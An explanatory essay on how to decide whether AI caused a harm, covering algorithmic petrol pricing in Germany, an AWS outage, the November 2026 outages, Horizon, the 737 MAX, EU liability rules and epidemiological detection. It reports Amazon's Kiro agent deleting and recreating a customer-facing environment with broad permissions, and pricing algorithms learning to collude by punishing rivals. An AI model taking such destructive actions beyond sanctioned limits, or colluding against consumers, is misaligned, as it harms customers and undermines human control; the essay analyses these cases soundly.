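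On April 21, 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included fraud, market manipulation and the use of "spoofing" algorithms. Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao had allegedly placed thousands of such E-mini orders just before the crash. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, but his plea doesn't establish how much of the fall his orders caused.

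Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found the spoofing, since their data contained only completed trades and a spoofer means to cancel the spoof orders before they trade. CME's marker wouldn't have exposed it either, because no label records the intention that distinguishes a spoofer from the many honest traders who also cancel large numbers of automated orders.

### Finding algorithms at German petrol stations

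Petrol stations in Germany have to disclose their prices to a public authority, but not how they set them. Pricing software that its sellers describe as AI became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, wanted to know what the software did to prices, and had no list of the stations that used it. Two of the researchers explain the method in Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

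1. They measured four features of each station's pricing: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to changes in the price of crude oil and in the local weather.
2. For each feature, they looked for a structural break, meaning a week after which the station's behaviour followed a different pattern. They chose the week with the highest F-statistic, a measure of how much better two separate patterns fit the data than a single one.
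3. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two of the four features fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.
4. They estimated how adoption changed each station's margin, which is roughly the difference between the price of petrol and what the station pays for it.

The last step is difficult because stations choose whether to adopt the software. A station might buy it because it expects good business, and would then have earned more anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, to predict whether a given station would. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and that help shouldn't depend on how one station is doing.

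Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. According to the abstract of an earlier version (2021), margins rose only at stations with local competitors, while Clark and Ershov describe a much stronger effect at those stations than at local monopolies. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Harrington (2024) quotes the study's finding that margins in these markets did not rise unless every station adopted.

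This pattern is the main evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had only become better at predicting when drivers would pay more, stations without rivals should have benefited too. The researchers also found that where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rivals to cut prices immediately in response has little reason to cut its own.

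Drivers would have had trouble noticing this. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase in its margin would add €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, which is less than many ordinary changes in petrol prices add.

### What the petrol study assumes

The analysis holds only if the breaks mark when stations adopted pricing software. A new manager, or a decision to set prices from headquarters, could also make a station change its prices more often and respond faster to rivals. Even a station where nothing changed has a week with the highest F-statistic for each measure, and two of those weeks can fall close together by chance. The timing is reassuring, because most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading, and chance pairs would be scattered over the whole period. But without a set of stations known to have adopted the software, nobody can calculate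 the method's recall or false positive rate.

The instrument relies on the assumption that a brand's adoption affects a station's margin only through the station's own adoption. If a brand introduced the software and told its stations to aim for higher margins at the same time, the method would attribute the effects of both to the software. The comparison with monopoly stations helps check for this, since such an instruction should have raised their margins too.

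The finding about retaliation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers identified adopters partly by their faster responses to competitors, so adopters would be expected to respond faster to price cuts. That selection doesn't explain why their response to price rises stayed the same, which makes this half of the result more informative.

The method also cannot tell AI from simpler software. A fixed rule such as "match the cheapest station within five minutes" would produce at least one of the same breaks, and probably two. The label "AI" comes from the software companies' promotional material. This may not matter to a driver who paid too much, but it makes the study better evidence of harm from automated pricing than from AI specifically.

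### Recognising collusion that nobody agreed to

Competing businesses collude tacitly when they keep prices high without communicating about it. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws don't prohibit this, and that authorities look for explicit communication because high prices alone are hard to attribute to collusion. In simulations, learning algorithms have sometimes learned to keep prices high by punishing any rival that undercuts them. Other combinations of algorithms made markets more competitive, so theory doesn't predict which will happen in practice.

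It's easier to find AI's part when competitors all use the same product. Harrington writes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted at German petrol stations. In the United States, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage by 2023, alleging that its software, which recommends rents, let landlords coordinate on higher rents. A court can establish from contracts and invoices that landlords used the software, and the dispute is about what it did. Researchers studying the petrol stations couldn't see which software each one used, and Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census to find out.

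They also suggest examining the pricing rules themselves, because an algorithm's rule is in its code, while people who collude tacitly keep theirs in their heads. This works well for a rule that a programmer wrote, but less well for a trained neural network or a language model. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values that an inspector can't simply read, and a language model may reason differently each time.

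Their proposal to test the algorithm in simulated markets seems more promising for such systems. An authority could simulate a rival's price cut and watch how the algorithm responds. An immediate matching cut would not be enough to show collusion, because competing stations match each other's prices all the time. The authority would need to see whether the algorithm returned to a high price once the rival raised its own, and whether it passed up profitable chances to undercut a rival that kept its price high.

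Collusion between AI traders would probably be harder to recognise than collusion between petrol stations. The German researchers had public prices, an approximate date for the pricing software's arrival and small local markets, some with stations that hadn't adopted it. In the E-mini market, the public can't see who places an order, and thousands of accounts trade at once. Automation was already so common by 2018 that there may be no clean "before" period and few manual traders for comparison. The exchange and the regulator can see the accounts, so they could search for groups of trading systems that stop competing on price and retaliate against any that offers a better deal. But traders also offer worse prices when markets become riskier, and they would all do so at about the same time without colluding.

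A regulator with suspicions would then need the firms' help to examine the systems. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, proposed a measure that might secure that help. If evidence emerged that algorithms were making collusion more common, a firm that broke competition law could be required to prove that its algorithm had not contributed.

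## When AI was involved, how is it decided whether AI was the cause?

People can agree that an AI system was involved in a failure but disagree about whether it was the cause. Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed in this way about an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and these engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

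Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the event affected a single service, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, a spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

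The Financial Times and Amazon hardly disagree about what happened in December. Amazon's post doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper reported the broad permissions and the missing approval. They mostly disagree about which of these facts to call the cause. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, but Amazon's post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

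### Would it have happened without Kiro?

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or condition. Both sides' preferred causes probably pass. If the engineer's role hadn't allowed deletion, Kiro couldn't have deleted anything. If Kiro had repaired the environment in place, the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day. The test doesn't rank causes, so it can't resolve the disagreement between Amazon and the newspaper over which one to emphasize.

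Amazon's main argument is that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is surely true, but it only means that outages of this kind can happen without AI, and AI may still have caused a particular one.

To apply the test to Kiro, someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Amazon could look at how its engineers handled similar faults before Kiro existed, or give the same task to several engineers who don't know the outcome. If nearly all of them repaired the environment without deleting it, Kiro made the difference. Running Kiro on the task many times would show whether the deletion was typical or rare, and the session log should show whether the engineer saw the plan before Kiro carried it out. According to The Decoder, Amazon has an internal postmortem, but outsiders can't run any of these checks.

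After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This change doesn't seem to show whether a person or an AI agent was at fault, because a second reviewer could catch a bad decision by either. The Decoder, however, thinks it fits badly with Amazon's claim of simple user error.

Another test is whether using AI raised the chance of such an error. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is hard to weigh without knowing whether it had looked for any. A fair comparison would count outages per change, for changes of similar difficulty made with similar permissions. Suppose engineers cause two outages in every 100,000 such changes and Kiro causes six. An outage would then be three times as likely with Kiro, but the rates wouldn't show whether the December outage was one of the extra ones. If the rates were equal, Kiro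 could still have caused this outage while avoiding others that engineers would have caused.

Amazon reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so AI's presence in many outages will be coincidental. But "coincidence" does not describe AI's role well in an outage where the tool itself carried out the deletion.

Amazon made a similar argument about its shopping site after news reports suggested that AI-written code had caused several outages. Amazon said that only one recent incident involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon might be right if the engineer would otherwise have read the same page and made the same mistake. But if the page was obviously old, or the bad advice was the tool's own inference, an engineer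 reading the page directly might have avoided the mistake. Amazon blamed its systems for letting one engineer's error spread too far, which could explain the size of the outage but not why the engineer made the error.

### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, several large American organisations had serious outages. Many people suspected AI. *National intelligence director* (Phillips, 2026) reports fears that AI agents were involved, and Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* describes speculation about new AI tools at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control.

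Some of the suspicion of AI rested on very little evidence. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News that "one guy in the tech industry" had suggested AI was responsible for disruptions at several banks and an airline, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*. Mullin theorized that programs that rewrite their own code had overwhelmed slower systems. He was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack.

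On November 18, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes. Senator Chuck Schumer replied that it was "too coincidental" for so many to happen within days, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The timing is weak evidence of an attack, partly because journalists and the public pay more attention to outages after the first few. But clustered outages can also share an unintended cause, and a possible one soon emerged.

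AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than people used to, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes, known as patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report from The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had privately told members of Congress that these fixes caused the outages. The newspaper cited three unnamed people. Several lawmakers said much the same in public. Administration officials, however, repeatedly cited patching but didn't say that AI had found the flaws, according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026).

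The explanation fits some of the outages much better than others:

- Microsoft 365 (November 12). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a hidden defect that made servers fail under heavy load, and says the conditions that day would not have caused a disruption without it. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).
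- The FAA (November 13). A contractor's technician was installing a router in Arkansas and didn't know that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. The installation set off a flood of messages across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Nothing in this account involves AI or a security patch.
- JPMorgan Chase (November 16). The bank blamed a software bug. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked "banking outages" to botched patches, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. Both could be true if the bug was in a patch.
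- The NSA (November 17). Clayton said that some systems didn't come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped to find those flaws.

Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). That doesn't fully settle whether AI played a part, because the company didn't say what the July fix was for, as the Associated Press notes in KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Nothing public suggests that the fix closed a flaw an AI had found, but if it did, Microsoft's outage would have something in common with the NSA's.

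The NSA outage is the strongest candidate for an AI-caused harm. AI helped find the flaws, the government told everyone to patch them at once, and the patching took down the network. (The Vanguard USA cites The Record as saying it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw, but CBS News and the Associated Press both report that AI helped.) Without AI, the NSA probably wouldn't have been installing those patches that autumn. That would make the outage AI-caused, even though the AI did what its users wanted and found real flaws.

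Whether AI counts as the cause depends on the comparison. Without any AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden for years. If only the attackers had AI, they might have found the flaws first, and the NSA could have suffered a break-in instead of a short outage. The first comparison suits someone asking what AI has changed, and the second is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to look for flaws with AI. Neither comparison shows that the AI was at fault, since people decided how fast to patch and how much to test.

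It's also plausible that AI raised the chance of outages in general. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix were equally likely to break something, there would be about eight times as many breakages. The real figure could be lower, because Microsoft delivers many fixes together, or higher, because staff have less time to test each one. Comparing the number of outages caused by patches before and after AI began finding so many flaws would provide much better evidence than six days of outages in November.

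People who agree that organisations rushed to patch can still disagree about which AI system prompted the rush. Common Dreams' *Ro Khanna Explains 'What's Really Going On' With Series of Tech Outages* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna blamed the release of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that he said lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks. On his account, organisations were hurrying mainly because attackers had a new tool. Records of when and why each organisation scheduled its patches could help to show whether it was responding to that tool or to the discovery of new flaws, though both probably added to the pressure.

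The FAA case shows the risk of applying one explanation to the whole cluster. Some lawmakers attributed the grounding of flights to AI-driven patching, but the FAA's later investigation pointed to a faulty cable installation. Even people who had rejected the theory of an AI attack could therefore wrongly blame AI for the grounding.

### Two faults that people took the blame for

Organisations have blamed people for machine errors before. In the best-known British case, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, called subpostmasters, because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on its data. Many others paid the supposed shortfalls from their own savings.

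In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. Because of a bug in Horizon, the screen didn't clear, and each press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded four transfers instead of one, which left the accounts £24,000 out. To someone looking only at the totals, this would look the same as theft or a careless mistake.

Such faults were hard for subpostmasters to prove. They couldn't see the underlying records, and many say the Post Office's helpline told them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but defendants didn't have it. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. From 2000, English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so defendants needed evidence of a fault that only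 the other side could see.

The subpostmasters exposed the faults by finding one another. Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, and 555 people eventually sued the Post Office together. The lawsuit forced the Post Office to hand over the error log and thousands of Fujitsu's internal reports. In December 2019, about 20 years after the first installations, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times.

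The fault in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner became known far sooner. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. An automatic system called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control.

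Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had no way to recognise it. To them, the failure looked like several confusing faults at once. Boeing said an existing procedure for a related fault would have dealt with it. Boeing also correctly pointed out that another crew had saved the same aircraft the previous day by switching off the motor that moved its tail. This made the second crew's response look like the cause.

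The flight data recorder revealed MCAS's role within weeks, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee released a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. That crew knew about MCAS and had switched off the motor, though they turned it back on when they couldn't move the tail by hand. After that crash it was much harder to believe that better pilots would solve the problem, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

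Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's dependence on one sensor, missing information in the manuals, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. As in the Kiro case, several of these factors pass the but-for test. The crash investigators had an independent second-by-second record of the aircraft's behaviour, whereas the subpostmasters had only Horizon's own figures, which were what was in dispute.

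### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which that person had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

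The Lion Air pilots fit this description well. They were formally in command of an aircraft whose behaviour Boeing hadn't explained to them. But they did have some control. The crew on the previous day's flight had coped, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, and the Indonesian investigators counted the crew's actions on the fatal flight among the causes. The pilots can be blamed too much even if their actions mattered.

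The subpostmasters had even less control, since they couldn't correct or even inspect the records that the Post Office used against them. Elish's idea explains why suspicion fell on them, as the people closest to the missing money. It doesn't fully explain why the blame lasted 20 years, which also depended on the Post Office's power to prosecute, its interest in defending Horizon and the courts' trust in computers.

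It's less clear that the AWS engineer was in a moral crumple zone. Amazon blamed the engineer for "user error", but it also said the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and somebody else at AWS may have granted them. One senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If so, the engineer should perhaps have watched Kiro more closely, and managers should have introduced a second-approval requirement before December. The session log and the history of those permissions would help divide the blame.

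This pattern can also occur without AI. The head of the FAA told Congress that the technician in Arkansas had "forced it through", while the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The technician, too, was close to a failure and didn't know about a hidden fault. Elish's idea gives investigators a reason to keep looking after they find such a person, because otherwise they may never examine the technology. But whether the person deserves the blame still depends on what they knew, what they could have done and whether it would have changed the outcome.

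### What the law does when proof is missing

People who need evidence about a machine often don't have it themselves. Fujitsu had the Horizon error log, and Amazon has Kiro's. The US transportation secretary accused L3Harris of failing to provide network logs after the flights were grounded, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). L3Harris said that officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since the day after the failure. The law can require whoever has the evidence to disclose it, or change which side loses when proof is missing.

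The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does both. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products that go on the market or into service after that date, so as of early December 2026 nobody can rely on it yet. AI systems already on sale stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes them count as new.

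The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for defects in it.

Suppose a dialysis machine controlled by AI removes too much fluid from a patient and injures her. She normally has to prove that the machine was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in four ways:

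- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't disclose that evidence. It does the same if the machine broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such an injury, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury.
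- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such a defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. She must first show that whatever she can't prove is at least likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. It can't reduce what it owes the patient just because somebody else's mistake also contributed. If a nurse entered the wrong setting and a defect in the machine made the result worse, the maker remains fully liable to the patient, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. An argument like Amazon's, that someone had misconfigured the system, would therefore not free the maker from liability if the product was also defective. The patient's own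 carelessness, however, could reduce her compensation.

These rules reverse the position of the Horizon defendants, who had to find evidence against a computer that the court presumed to be reliable. But a court could order the maker to compensate the patient because the maker withheld its logs, even if her illness caused the injury. Anyone who counted such judgments to measure how often AI causes harm would have to allow for such errors.

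The directive would also have done little for the people in most of the other cases. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Property and data used exclusively for work don't count. A business that lost sales during a cloud outage couldn't claim, and neither could someone whose only loss was money that faulty accounting software wrongly said they owed. A court's power to order a maker to hand over records doesn't help if a patient never suspects the machine, or if the maker never kept a log.

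The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those against companies that make or use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had influenced the AI's output, if this was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage, the step Amazon disputes in the case of Kiro.

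The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault. If an AI agent deletes a small company's customer records, the company may have to show under that law that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the deletion, even if only the agent's developer can read its log.

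## How large must a thinly spread harm be before statistics can find it?

The EU's new liability rules help a patient who already suspects a particular machine, but they do little for the victims of a diffuse harm, a small rise in the frequency of something that was already common. Each victim looks like the people who would have suffered the harm without AI, so only a comparison of large groups can reveal the rise. Medicine has long made such comparisons, and the histories of two drugs show that their success depends heavily on how rare the harm was before.

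### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in late 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Around 1960, doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium saw many babies whose hands grew directly from their shoulders, a condition called phocomelia that had been rare until then. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about an American physician, people considered genetics, pollution and radiation before the geneticist Widukind Lenz made the connection to thalidomide in November 1961. An Australian doctor, McBride, independently reached the same conclusion, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). The drug, which had harmed more than 10,000 children, left the British market that month and most others by 1962, and the wave of birth defects ended.

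Four years is a long time for such a distinctive harm. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first documented case to 1956, before the drug went on sale. But individual doctors could find the cause without a huge study because such defects were otherwise so rare. Suppose a defect normally affects one baby in 100,000. A clinic that delivers 1,000 babies a year would see about one case a century on average, so three in a year would be a strong hint that something had changed, and a doctor could ask the three mothers what they had taken.

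The harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, was much harder to detect. Over 80 million people took the drug between May 1999 and September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to suspect the tablets. Voluntary reports of side effects are a poor way to find such a rise. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

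The first clear warning came from a randomised trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. Its results appeared in late 2000 and showed more heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Later papers disagree about how many more, with Moslemzadeh and colleagues giving 2.4 times as many and *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* giving five times. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that no patients in the trial took a placebo, so the investigators could suggest that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial with a placebo group found 1.9 times as many cardiovascular events among Vioxx users. Merck withdrew the drug more than five years after its launch.

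That trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which would mean about 1.3 million among 80 million users. This figure is very rough because it assumes that everyone who took Vioxx ran the same risk as the trial's patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clearly higher risk only after three months of continuous use.

Ordinary medical records could have revealed the problem sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British family doctors' records and found 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. A signal appeared after three years of sales when they compared these patients with similar users who hadn't, and after two years when they compared each patient's Vioxx use just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*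 found a strong association in European records from as early as the third quarter of 2000. But all these researchers already knew which drug and which harm to check.

### The doubling rule

Relative risk, or RR, is the frequency of a harm among exposed people divided by its frequency among unexposed people. In a hypothetical example, 14 in every 100,000 people who don't use AI go to hospital each year after taking the wrong dose of a medicine. Using AI raises this by 10%, to 15.4 in every 100,000, so RR is 15.4 / 14 = 1.1.

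The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of their cases that exceeds what would have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

In the example it is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. Roughly one in eleven cases among AI users is an extra one.

Some American courts apply this reasoning to individual claims. Civil cases usually require a claimant to show that the exposure "more likely than not" caused their illness, and these courts accept that it did if RR is above 2, because the fraction is then above 50%. Under a strict version of this rule, no AI user in the example could win on the statistics alone, even if AI had caused thousands of hospitalizations.

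Other courts treat an RR of 2 as a starting point, according to *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges. If genes account for half of the cases that occur without the exposure, a claimant who doesn't have those genes might need an RR of only just over 1.5. Laleng and Feeny (2021) note in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* that Britain's Supreme Court has discussed a "doubles-the-risk" test without rejecting it. The man who sued Rochester over typhoid might have struggled under a strict rule. The city's typhoid total that year was only about 1.3 times the highest of the previous nine years, though the ratio was presumably higher among people who drank the polluted water.

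*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) raises a more basic objection to the rule, which is that the attributable fraction is not the probability that the exposure caused a given case. In one of its examples, 24 people develop leukaemia in the 20 years after a nuclear test, six of them in the last five years. The radiation may have caused six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18, or it may have brought every case forward by five years. Either way, there are six more cases by year 20 than without the test, so the fraction is 25%. But in the second version the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, and even a perfect comparison group couldn't show which version was true.

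In a more extreme example, an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. With a constant death rate, RR is exactly 2 and the fraction is 50%, although the exposure hastened every death. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls treating the fraction as the probability of causation one of the most common errors experts make, and says the error has entered precedents and legislation.

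The problem may be worse for AI, which could easily prevent some cases while causing others. Suppose chatbots prevent 4 of the 14 dosing accidents per 100,000 users but cause 5.4 new ones. The total is still 15.4 and the fraction is still 9%, but AI caused 35% of the users' accidents. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows that even data from a large, well-run trial usually give only a range for the probability that an exposure caused a given case. In the dosing example, the range is 9% to 100%. An RR below 2 therefore doesn't show that AI probably wasn't the cause.

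### How many people a study needs

A study has to detect the rise before any court can argue about RR. The simplest design compares equal groups of users and non-users and counts person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. Researchers often choose a significance level of 5%, so they would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if AI had no effect. They also often aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

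For a rare harm, the number of person-years needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the yearly rate among non-users and r₁ the rate among users. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For the hypothetical dosing accidents:

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
2. r₀ + r₁ = 0.00014 + 0.000154 = 0.000294
3. (r₁ − r₀)² = 0.000014² = 0.000000000196
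4. 0.000294 / 0.000000000196 = 1,500,000
5. n = 7.84 × 1,500,000 = 11,760,000, or about 11.8 million person-years per group

On average, a study of that size would record about 1,650 accidents among non-users and 1,810 among users. It needs that many accidents for the gap of about 165 to stand out from chance variation, which would typically be around 60.

If a billion people used AI, about 140,000 of them would have such an accident every year even if AI caused none. A 10% rise would add 14,000 a year. The table shows how both numbers change with the size of the rise.

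| Rise among users | Person-years needed per group | Extra cases a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.13 billion | 1,400 |
| 10% | 11.8 million | 14,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 70,000 |
| 100% | 168,000 | 140,000 |

A more common harm is easier to study. If it affected one person in 100 each year, detecting a 10% rise would require only about 165,000 person-years of data per group.

A large country's health records could cover 12 million people, so the number of people needed doesn't by itself make a 10% rise undetectable. Bias is probably the bigger problem, since a larger study doesn't remove it. Starting from the same patients, Moslemzadeh and colleagues used two methods to estimate the extra risk over the whole period that Vioxx was on sale, and got 18% with one and 83% with the other. A difference that large could easily hide or imitate a 10% rise. Green and colleagues cite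 epidemiologists who are wary of any relative risk below 2, or even 3, unless it comes from an experiment.

### Why AI is harder to study than a drug

People who never took Vioxx were clearly unexposed to it, but people who never open a chatbot may still get AI medical advice from a doctor who uses one or from one of the many web pages that contain AI text. If bad advice reaches both chatbot users and non-users, the difference in harm between them shrinks even as the total harm grows. The few people who avoid AI altogether may also be unusual in ways that affect their health.

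Prescription records show the drug, the dose and the date, but a patient's file rarely mentions chatbot use. If researchers rely on people's memories instead, they will put some people in the wrong group. Suppose 20% of the people classed as users don't use AI and 20% of those classed as non-users do. Even if these errors are unrelated to the accidents, the measured rise in accidents falls from 10% to about 6%, and the study needs about 33 million person-years per group instead of 11.8 million.

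A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 contained the same drug as one sold in 1999, so evidence could build up over years. An AI company may replace a model within months. A two-year study then measures an average over several models, which may hide the harm caused by one version. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It studies what happened after ChatGPT's release, but the technology, students' use of it and instructors' policies have all changed since then.

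Heavy users also differ from other people. Someone who often asks a chatbot about doses probably takes more medicines than average, and so would have more dosing accidents even without AI. Comparing each person with their own past, as in the Vioxx study, removes the effect of differences between people that stay constant over time. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that this method exaggerates the risk when use of a drug is rising, and AI use has been rising quickly.

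### Experiments, releases and outages

The best way to deal with such differences is to assign access to AI at random. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly chose which students could use AI during a learning session, and supplied ChatGPT accounts that recorded how many prompts each student sent. Those records also solve the problem of poor usage data, but nobody is going to run such an experiment for the millions of person-years needed to find a rare harm.

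Companies can run much bigger experiments on their own systems. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba gave some of its human customer service staff access to an AI assistant and recorded how much they used it. Full use cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 32.3%. The effect of having access was about a quarter as large, because many staff with access didn't use the assistant. The same dilution would make harm much harder to detect. If only a quarter of the people with access used AI, a 10% rise in dosing accidents among users would appear as a 2.5% rise in the whole group, and a study would need about 180 million person-years per group to detect it.

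A company's release schedule sometimes creates a natural experiment, in which researchers compare groups they didn't assign. The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it released the tool in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in Australia and in the other three countries, so anything that affected both groups equally would cancel out. The researchers knew who had access to the tool but couldn't reliably tell who had used it. Eleven weeks is also a short time in which to detect a rare harm. Even if all of Australia's population of about 27 million served as the comparison group, they would contribute only 5.7 million person-years.

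ChatGPT's sudden release in November 2022 affected everyone at once, but not equally. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* compares courses where AI could easily do the students' work with courses where it couldn't, before and after the release. The comparison shows the release's effect only if the two kinds of course would otherwise have followed similar trends.

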